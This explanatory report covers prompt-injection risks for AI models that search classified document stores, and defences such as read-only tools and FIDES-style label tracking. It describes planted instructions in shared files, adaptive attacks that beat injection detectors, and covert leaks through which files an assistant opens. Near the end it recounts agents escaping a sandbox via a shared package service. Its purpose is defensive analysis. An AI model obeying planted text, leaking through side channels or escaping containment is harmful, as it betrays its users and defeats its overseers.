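Isolation doesn't separate Kim from Ortiz, because both work on the same Top Secret network with the same shared folders. Only the compartment keeps Kim from the ALDER-BIRCH material. Yang and colleagues' models were very bad at resisting this kind of internal leakage. Anyone who can add a file to a widely read collection and open the shared folder could be the insider.

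Files also come in from outside. Intelligence agencies collect foreign documents, web pages and intercepted messages for what outsiders wrote in them, and an adversary may guess that an assistant will read them. Contractors and allies send files too. Staff may scan incoming files for malware before moving them onto the network, but an instruction in plain language isn't malware and would probably pass the scan.

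An outside attacker would still need a way to get the information out. They might have an accomplice on the network, or the assistant might put BIRCH material into a report that the agency later shares with an ally. This is much harder than it was in EchoLeak. But an attacker who only wants to corrupt the agency's work doesn't need to get anything out. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, planted text made GPT-5.4 insert damaging admissions into legal filings in up to 88% of cases. An adversary could similarly try to make an assistant leave a missile shipment out of its summary.

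The risk varies greatly between collections. The old reports in an archive like Terrier's are fairly safe, provided the scans are genuine, because staff at Rocky Flats in the 1960s were not writing instructions for language models. A shared drive to which hundreds of people can add files deserves much less trust.

### Screening files before ingestion

An agency can scan each file for planted instructions before indexing it. Several companies sell or publish detectors for this, usually small language models trained on examples of attacks. These detectors catch crude attacks but do badly against an adaptive attacker, who changes the text after each failure.

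In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated attacker beat three of these detectors, from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and Google (Model Armor), more than 90% of the time. Human attackers did at least as well. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against indirect injection, and its adaptive attacks beat each one more than half the time.

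The automated attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score, which an insider on a classified network normally couldn't, so the result somewhat overstates the risk from such an insider. But if the agency uses a commercial detector, an insider may be able to buy a copy and test attacks on it outside the network.

False alarms limit how strict the scanner can be. In a store of two million documents, a false alarm rate of 1% would send 20,000 harmless files to human reviewers. Genuine documents also contain many instructions, such as orders, checklists and requests to forward a report, and planted instructions may be worded the same way.

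There is also little research on defending the document store before retrieval. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, classified 135 studies and found 42 that mainly attacked the store at this stage, but only four that mainly defended it. Many later defences look for text that stands out from the rest of the collection, but recent attacks use fluent text that fits in.

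A simpler check looks for text that people can't see. Software can compare the text extracted from a file with the text visible on the page, and reject the file if they differ. This would catch white text on a white background without judging its meaning. It wouldn't catch a visible instruction, like the one in the note about the port.

An agency can also restrict where files come from. LLNL's guidance recommends provenance checks, lists of approved sources, digital signatures and controlled update procedures. Limiting who can add new files seems particularly worthwhile. In one comparison on two models, Yang and colleagues' attacks succeeded 50% to 75% of the time when the attacker added a new file named after the task, but at most 10% of the time when the attacker altered an existing file.

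A signature proves who submitted a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the content may still be harmful. Signatures may deter insiders because they give investigators a name. Accepting files only from approved sources can't solve the problem for foreign documents, which the agency wants to read even though it doesn't trust their authors.

For those, the agency could separate the first two conditions instead. Ortiz could choose between a session that searches imported files but no compartments, and one that searches ALDER-BIRCH material but only vetted files. The planted note and the BIRCH report would then never enter the same context. But Ortiz's work may consist of comparing imported files with compartment material. The sessions would also need separate memories, or a stored instruction could move from one to the other.

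### Trained resistance

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in the documents they read. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the previous version, Opus 4.8.

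Models can quickly become more resistant to planted instructions. In a test by Yang and colleagues, planted text succeeded 50% of the time against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 37% against version 3.7 and 0% against version 3.8. An agency benefits only if it runs the newer model, and models may well reach classified networks late.

Resistance can also depend heavily on wording and setting. In *The Framing Gap*, ten standard injection types never worked on GPT-4o, but when the attackers presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement, their strongest wordings worked every time. The ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid trials. Something in the product apparently helped, but the paper couldn't determine what.

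VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 prompt-injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards, the rate still reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. An insider who can keep adding files can make many attempts.

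Yang and colleagues also tested planted programs, where the user asked the agent to run a script that the attacker had supplied or replaced. GPT-6 Astra, which had resisted all the planted text, failed in 80% to 100% of these cases, Sonnet 5 in 50% to 80%, and Opus 5 in 3% to 27%. An assistant that searches classified files should probably not be able to run programs it finds among them.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker program that adapted over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with their default safety settings, all revealed every secret they held. The only defence the attacker did not break was ordinary code that checked each response before the user saw it. With this check in place, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks.

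That last result probably doesn't carry over to document stores. The test involved a few specific secrets, which code can search for. The output filter in Liu and colleagues' experiment had to protect whole documents, and it let nearly half of the hidden facts through.

Training a model to resist planted instructions is still worthwhile because it makes successful attacks rarer and places little burden on users. But it doesn't provide the guarantee that the access rules require. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

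### Read-only assistants

A read-only assistant can search and answer but can't send messages, save files or change records, so its safety doesn't depend on recognising planted text. LLNL recommends read-only tools by default, credentials that expire quickly, and human approval for destructive actions.

The restriction has to cover every route out of the assistant. The chat window must not load images or link previews from other servers, which Copilot's chat window did in EchoLeak. The assistant must not write to shared memory or send search queries to a service whose logs people without BIRCH approval can read.

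A read-only assistant can still give Ortiz a false or incomplete answer. Ortiz may also copy a disguised secret into an email to Kim by hand. Source links help with false answers because Ortiz can open the note about the port and see where a claim came from.

The main drawback is inconvenience. Newer assistants appeal to staff largely because they draft reports, file them and send them to the right people. An agency could let the assistant write only to places that nobody but the user can read, such as a private drafts folder, and require Ortiz to move the file from there. This adds a step to every shared document, but it gives ordinary software a fixed point at which to compare the draft's label with the recipients' permissions.

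## FIDES: carrying labels through the model's context

Ortiz is allowed to read the Norvane report, so an access filter on the search would let Ortiz's assistant retrieve it and couldn't stop the assistant from saving a summary where Kim could open it. FIDES, a research system from Microsoft described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels everything an assistant reads and uses those labels to decide what the assistant may do next. It applies information-flow control, which Denning described in 1976, to a language model that can use tools.

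### How FIDES works

Each data item has two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the item, and the integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it.

The assistant works in a loop. A planning model reads the conversation so far and proposes a tool call, such as a search or an email. Ordinary software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. FIDES also keeps a pair of labels for the whole conversation, which is the model's context, and updates them whenever the model reads something new. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one file and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a context containing both. One untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted.

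FIDES treats every part of the context as having influenced whatever the model writes, so the output gets the context's labels. Paraphrasing a secret defeats a filter that looks for matching words, but it doesn't change the labels, because FIDES never examines the wording.

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the model chose it in a trusted context. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Under the second rule alone, planted text can still steer the assistant but can't make it send data to people who aren't permitted to read it.

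In the benchmark tests, a tool that sends data had to satisfy only one of the two rules, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper that uses the same policies. A user whose context is trusted can therefore send a file to anybody, on the assumption that the disclosure is deliberate. That may suit a company, but Ortiz's clearance doesn't include authority to show BIRCH material to Kim, even deliberately. An agency would have to apply the second rule to every call.

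### Keeping text out of the planner's context

With only these rules, the assistant can't take any consequential action after it reads a single outside email, because its context is then untrusted.

FIDES therefore hides text from the planning model. If a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context has, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use that name in a later tool call, and the software fills in the text. For example, the model can forward three emails to a colleague without reading them.

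Summarising the emails requires a model to read them, so FIDES gives them to a second, isolated model that has no tools. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, with the combined labels of everything that model read. Planted text could make the summary wrong or empty, but it couldn't trigger a tool call.

Some plans depend on the content of the hidden text. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any of the emails contains a meeting request. The planning model can open the variable, which adds the emails' labels to its context, or it can query the isolated model for a yes-or-no answer and open only that. A one-bit answer is too small to hold an instruction, so a policy could reasonably let the assistant act on it.

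That exception is much less safe for secrets. If the question is whether an air defence battalion is arriving by sea, answering "yes" reveals the classified fact.

### Security and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) settings. The attacker knew which tools the assistant had and planted instructions in data the assistant would read. These instructions succeeded 152 times against a basic assistant with no policy checks and 21 times against FIDES with its checks turned off. With the checks on, they never succeeded against either assistant. The checks therefore provide the security, while the variables and the isolated model recover some of the usefulness lost to the checks.

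The table gives the percentage of tasks that each assistant, running on GPT-4o, completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column is the unweighted average of the four settings.

| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

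FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic assistant with checks, but 34 points fewer than the unprotected one, a loss of two in every five tasks the assistant could otherwise do. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic assistant with checks grew to 16 points. Both models are old now, and newer ones would probably lose less. Some of the loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

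Costa and colleagues made the test easier for FIDES by marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels missed nothing. They also hid text only when its integrity label, not its confidentiality label, required it. The results are therefore good evidence about planted instructions, but they provide little evidence about how often compartments would hinder an assistant.

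### From reader lists to compartments

Costa and colleagues don't cover compartments, but their method could extend to them if, for example, Denning's combined label replaced the list of readers. The context would then take the highest level and all the compartments of everything the planning model has read.

Suppose Ortiz's assistant reads a Secret ALDER chunk and a Top Secret BIRCH chunk. Everything it writes from then on is labeled Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH. Kim may read the first chunk but not the answer, even if the model used only that chunk to write it. Compilation could raise the label further.

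In the Norvane case, reading the ALDER-BIRCH report would raise the context's label to Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH, and the software would refuse to save anything in a folder that Kim can open. It would have a second reason to refuse if the planted note counted as untrusted, but a cleared colleague wrote the note, and an agency might well trust its own staff's files. If it did, the confidentiality check would still prevent the leak, but nothing would prevent the note from making the assistant delete a file.

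Need-to-know groups combine differently, because a reader has to belong to only one of a document's groups. Suppose one report is open to the engineering and safety groups, and another to safety and transport. Text drawn from both should be available only to people who could open both. That includes anyone in safety and anyone in both engineering and transport, but not someone who is only in engineering. The software has to store the two conditions separately and apply both, because merging the groups into one list of three would give that engineer access.

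### Label creep

The label on an assistant's context can rise as the assistant reads, but never fall, which leads to an effect called label creep. Suppose Ortiz spends a morning asking Secret questions about the port, and the results include one ALDER-BIRCH chunk. Every later answer in that session is then labelled Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH, including one about the harbour's opening hours.

It can happen quickly. If the ALDER-BIRCH chunks, a tenth of the example store, are evenly spread and each question retrieves ten chunks, there is a 96% chance that Ortiz's context contains at least one of them after three questions (1 − 0.9³⁰). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, several universities and other companies, warns that every item can end up with every label, which makes tracking them useless.

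Careful design reduces the problem. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the structure of AI agent systems and measured how much less useful the labels made them. The loss depended substantially on the size of the system and how designers distributed tools within it, and some structural features predicted it closely (a rank correlation of up to 0.96). But design alone couldn't prevent the loss entirely, so they conclude that systems also need a way to lower labels.

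Bhatt and colleagues proposed the simplest remedy, which is to retrieve only what every recipient may read. The model then cannot use BIRCH reports, even as background.

Another remedy is to start a fresh context for each task or subtask. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an assistant can give part of its work to a helper with its own context and label. The helper returns a sealed result, and the main assistant's label rises only if the assistant opens it. Unlike the isolated model in FIDES, the helper may use tools, within the limits its label sets.

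Suppose Ortiz asks the assistant to put a summary of the Norvane report in the BIRCH team's folder, then send Kim a Secret berth schedule. The table compares an assistant that reads everything in one context with one that hides the report in a variable.

| Step | One context | Report in a variable |
|---|---|---|
| Find the report | Context rises to Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH | Context stays Secret |
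| Summarise it | Planning model writes the summary | Isolated model writes it into a Top Secret ALDER-BIRCH variable |
| Save the summary for the BIRCH team | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send Kim the schedule | Refused | Allowed |

Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues for labeling a model's output more precisely. It first estimates which sources influenced an answer, then has the model answer again using only those. If the BIRCH chunk isn't among them, the second answer doesn't need its label.

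None of this helps when Kim needs a fact that appears only in a BIRCH document, because a person then has to authorise its release. FIDES's policies let a person approve a call that the software would otherwise block, but the approver can't simply be the user. Ortiz would have to send the request to an official with authority over BIRCH material, who would need to see the exact text and the recipients.

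### What better planning recovers

Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. In FIDES, the planning model isn't given the policies and discovers them when its calls are refused. PRUDENTIA gives the model each tool's policy and the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, the model must also explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

PRUDENTIA can also ask a user to endorse untrusted data, meaning to vouch for it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues considered an equivalent for secrets, in which a person would lower an item's confidentiality label for general use. They left it out because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and they prefer approval of each call. The same caution seems appropriate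 for compartmented information.

On AgentDojo with o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals across all its successful tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, although it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). These counts assume that a person would have approved every request in a successful task.

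Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to systems like FIDES. An unprotected assistant looks very capable in benchmarks that let it act without approval, but real products such as GitHub Copilot ask before risky steps. When the basic assistant had to ask before every consequential action, it completed only 24.3% of tasks without needing approval. People who see too many of these requests start to approve them without reading them.

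This argument is strong for a company that would otherwise use approval prompts. An agency may otherwise use a read-only assistant, which needs no approvals because it takes no actions. For that agency, labels are worth the effort mainly if staff want the assistant to file reports and send messages.

### What the model's choices give away

FIDES tracks text, but an assistant's decisions can also reveal what it has read. Suppose Ortiz's assistant reads the Norvane report and then opens a Secret berth schedule only if a shipment is due. Kim can see on the shared drive when somebody last opened the schedule, so Kim can tell whether a shipment is due even though no BIRCH text has moved. An attacker could plant an instruction that makes the assistant leak information this way. By opening or not opening each of five files, the assistant could signal any date in March, because there are 2⁵ = 32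 possible combinations.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers direct movement of data but not what an observer can infer from timing or from which tools the assistant calls.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) argues that the guarantee is weakest when an assistant writes and runs its own code, because a program can leak a secret efficiently through its choices. The paper also objects to the policy's exception for small values such as yes or no, because an auditor who looks at one run can't tell whether such a value was harmless or a leak. FIDES's benchmark tests didn't use that exception.

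They found leaks of this kind in CaMeL, a similar defence that tries to track decisions as well as data. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret decision changes it, but not when the decision leaves it unchanged. An unchanged variable can therefore reveal that a bank balance is above some threshold. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that the label tracking doesn't cover. An attacker could use repeated retries to extract a whole secret, one bit at a time.

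Garby and colleagues address this with LLMbda, a small programming language for building assistants. When a LLMbda program makes a decision based on secret data, everything it does as a result also gets the secret label. They proved that this gives noninterference for every program in the language, including those a model writes as it goes, and checked the proof in the proof language Lean. BIRCH reports then can't affect what Kim sees, though Kim might learn something from whether the program finishes.

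Costa and colleagues reply that noninterference would be too restrictive. Once an assistant had read a secret, it could call almost no tool whose effects an outsider might observe. After opening a BIRCH report, Ortiz's assistant couldn't even send Kim a schedule that Kim is allowed to read, because the decision to send it might depend on the report. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee as a compromise between security and usefulness, and note that some phone and browser security tools are built on the same compromise.

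Experiments with LLMbda suggest that an assistant can sometimes provide the stronger guarantee and still complete most of its tasks. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an assistant written in LLMbda completed 75% with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs of the LLMbda assistant failed. Both involved a request to pay whatever a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file.

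This is a small test, with 16 tasks run three times each and margins of error of about 20 percentage points. The assistant also did better because it could endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data can't release a secret, so endorsement can't help Ortiz send anything to Kim. Costa and colleagues' objection therefore still seems right for compartments.

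An agency can reduce the leak without full noninterference by limiting what Kim can observe. For example, it could hide when other people opened files and keep the assistant's activity log from ordinary users. It could also do all BIRCH work in separate sessions that can't affect anything Kim sees.

### Saved answers and memory

A saved answer must keep the combined label of its sources, or a later session could treat the text as harmless.

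In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built an assistant that does this. In their example, a user asks the assistant on Monday to save the details of an invoice containing an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. The account number can be dangerous without including any instruction, so a scan for planted commands could miss it.

SPA's planning model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. Software then checks the labels of the data and decisions in the plan, and runs the plan exactly as written or not at all. It stores each result with its labels. On the next request, the planning model receives only a description of the result's format and purpose, which an earlier planning model wrote before the result existed. If the new plan needs the result, the software retrieves it with its original labels. In an agency, the description might need a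 label too, since even "BIRCH reports on Norvane" is revealing.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into several requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

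The label checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and prevented very few attacks, because planning in advance had already stopped almost all of them. The benchmark may understate the value of the checks, since Girrens and Wang concede that its attack hardly tests instructions or data stored in memory for a later request. The memory itself worked fairly well. With the checks on, later plans retrieved the saved result they needed 89.9% of the time when the earlier request had saved it.

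Memory that mixes sources is as prone to label creep as a session. The personal assistant in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* labels each note with the people who may see it, and limits label creep by writing a separate note for each group of readers when possible. Ortiz's assistant could do the same by saving one ALDER note and one ALDER-BIRCH note from a session, as long as it wrote the ALDER note in a context without BIRCH text. When a note has to combine sources, the paper's assistant lets only people who may read all of them see it. In a small test of eight cases, this rule kept every note usable, whereas a rule against saving any combined note left none.

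Liu also allows an authorised person to release a note, but only that exact note and only to a named set of people. The release doesn't cover later summaries, so if an official releases a paragraph about Norvane to Kim, Kim can't see a summary of that paragraph until the official releases the summary too. This is inconvenient, but otherwise a single decision could release an unlimited number of texts that the official has never seen.

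Liu's system also records the sources of every note. If somebody withdraws or replaces a source, the assistant stops using every note that depends on it. That would help with the mislabeled Norvane report, because correcting the report would also stop the assistant from using answers based on it.

### What label tracking depends on

None of these papers describes a government deployment, although some of the people who wrote *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* received US military research funding from DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. The experiments all used simulated offices, banks, websites and conversations.

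An agency would need accurate labels before using FIDES, because the system would copy an error such as a missing BIRCH marking into every answer that drew on the document. Labels that software infers can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, and acknowledge that other people may have received it. They suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after scanning it for planted instructions, but the guarantee would then depend on the scanner's accuracy. The software would also apply the wrong person's permissions if the login system confused Kim with Ortiz.

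The software that stores, combines and checks labels must also run outside the model, where the model can't change it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program. Separate software has to check every action the model proposes before it happens.

An assistant could also get around the label checks indirectly, through a service it is allowed to use. In the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the test environment blocked direct internet connections but let agents download software packages through a shared service. The agents used that service to exchange messages and reach outside systems. On a classified network, a shared cache, search log or file-conversion service could provide a similar route.
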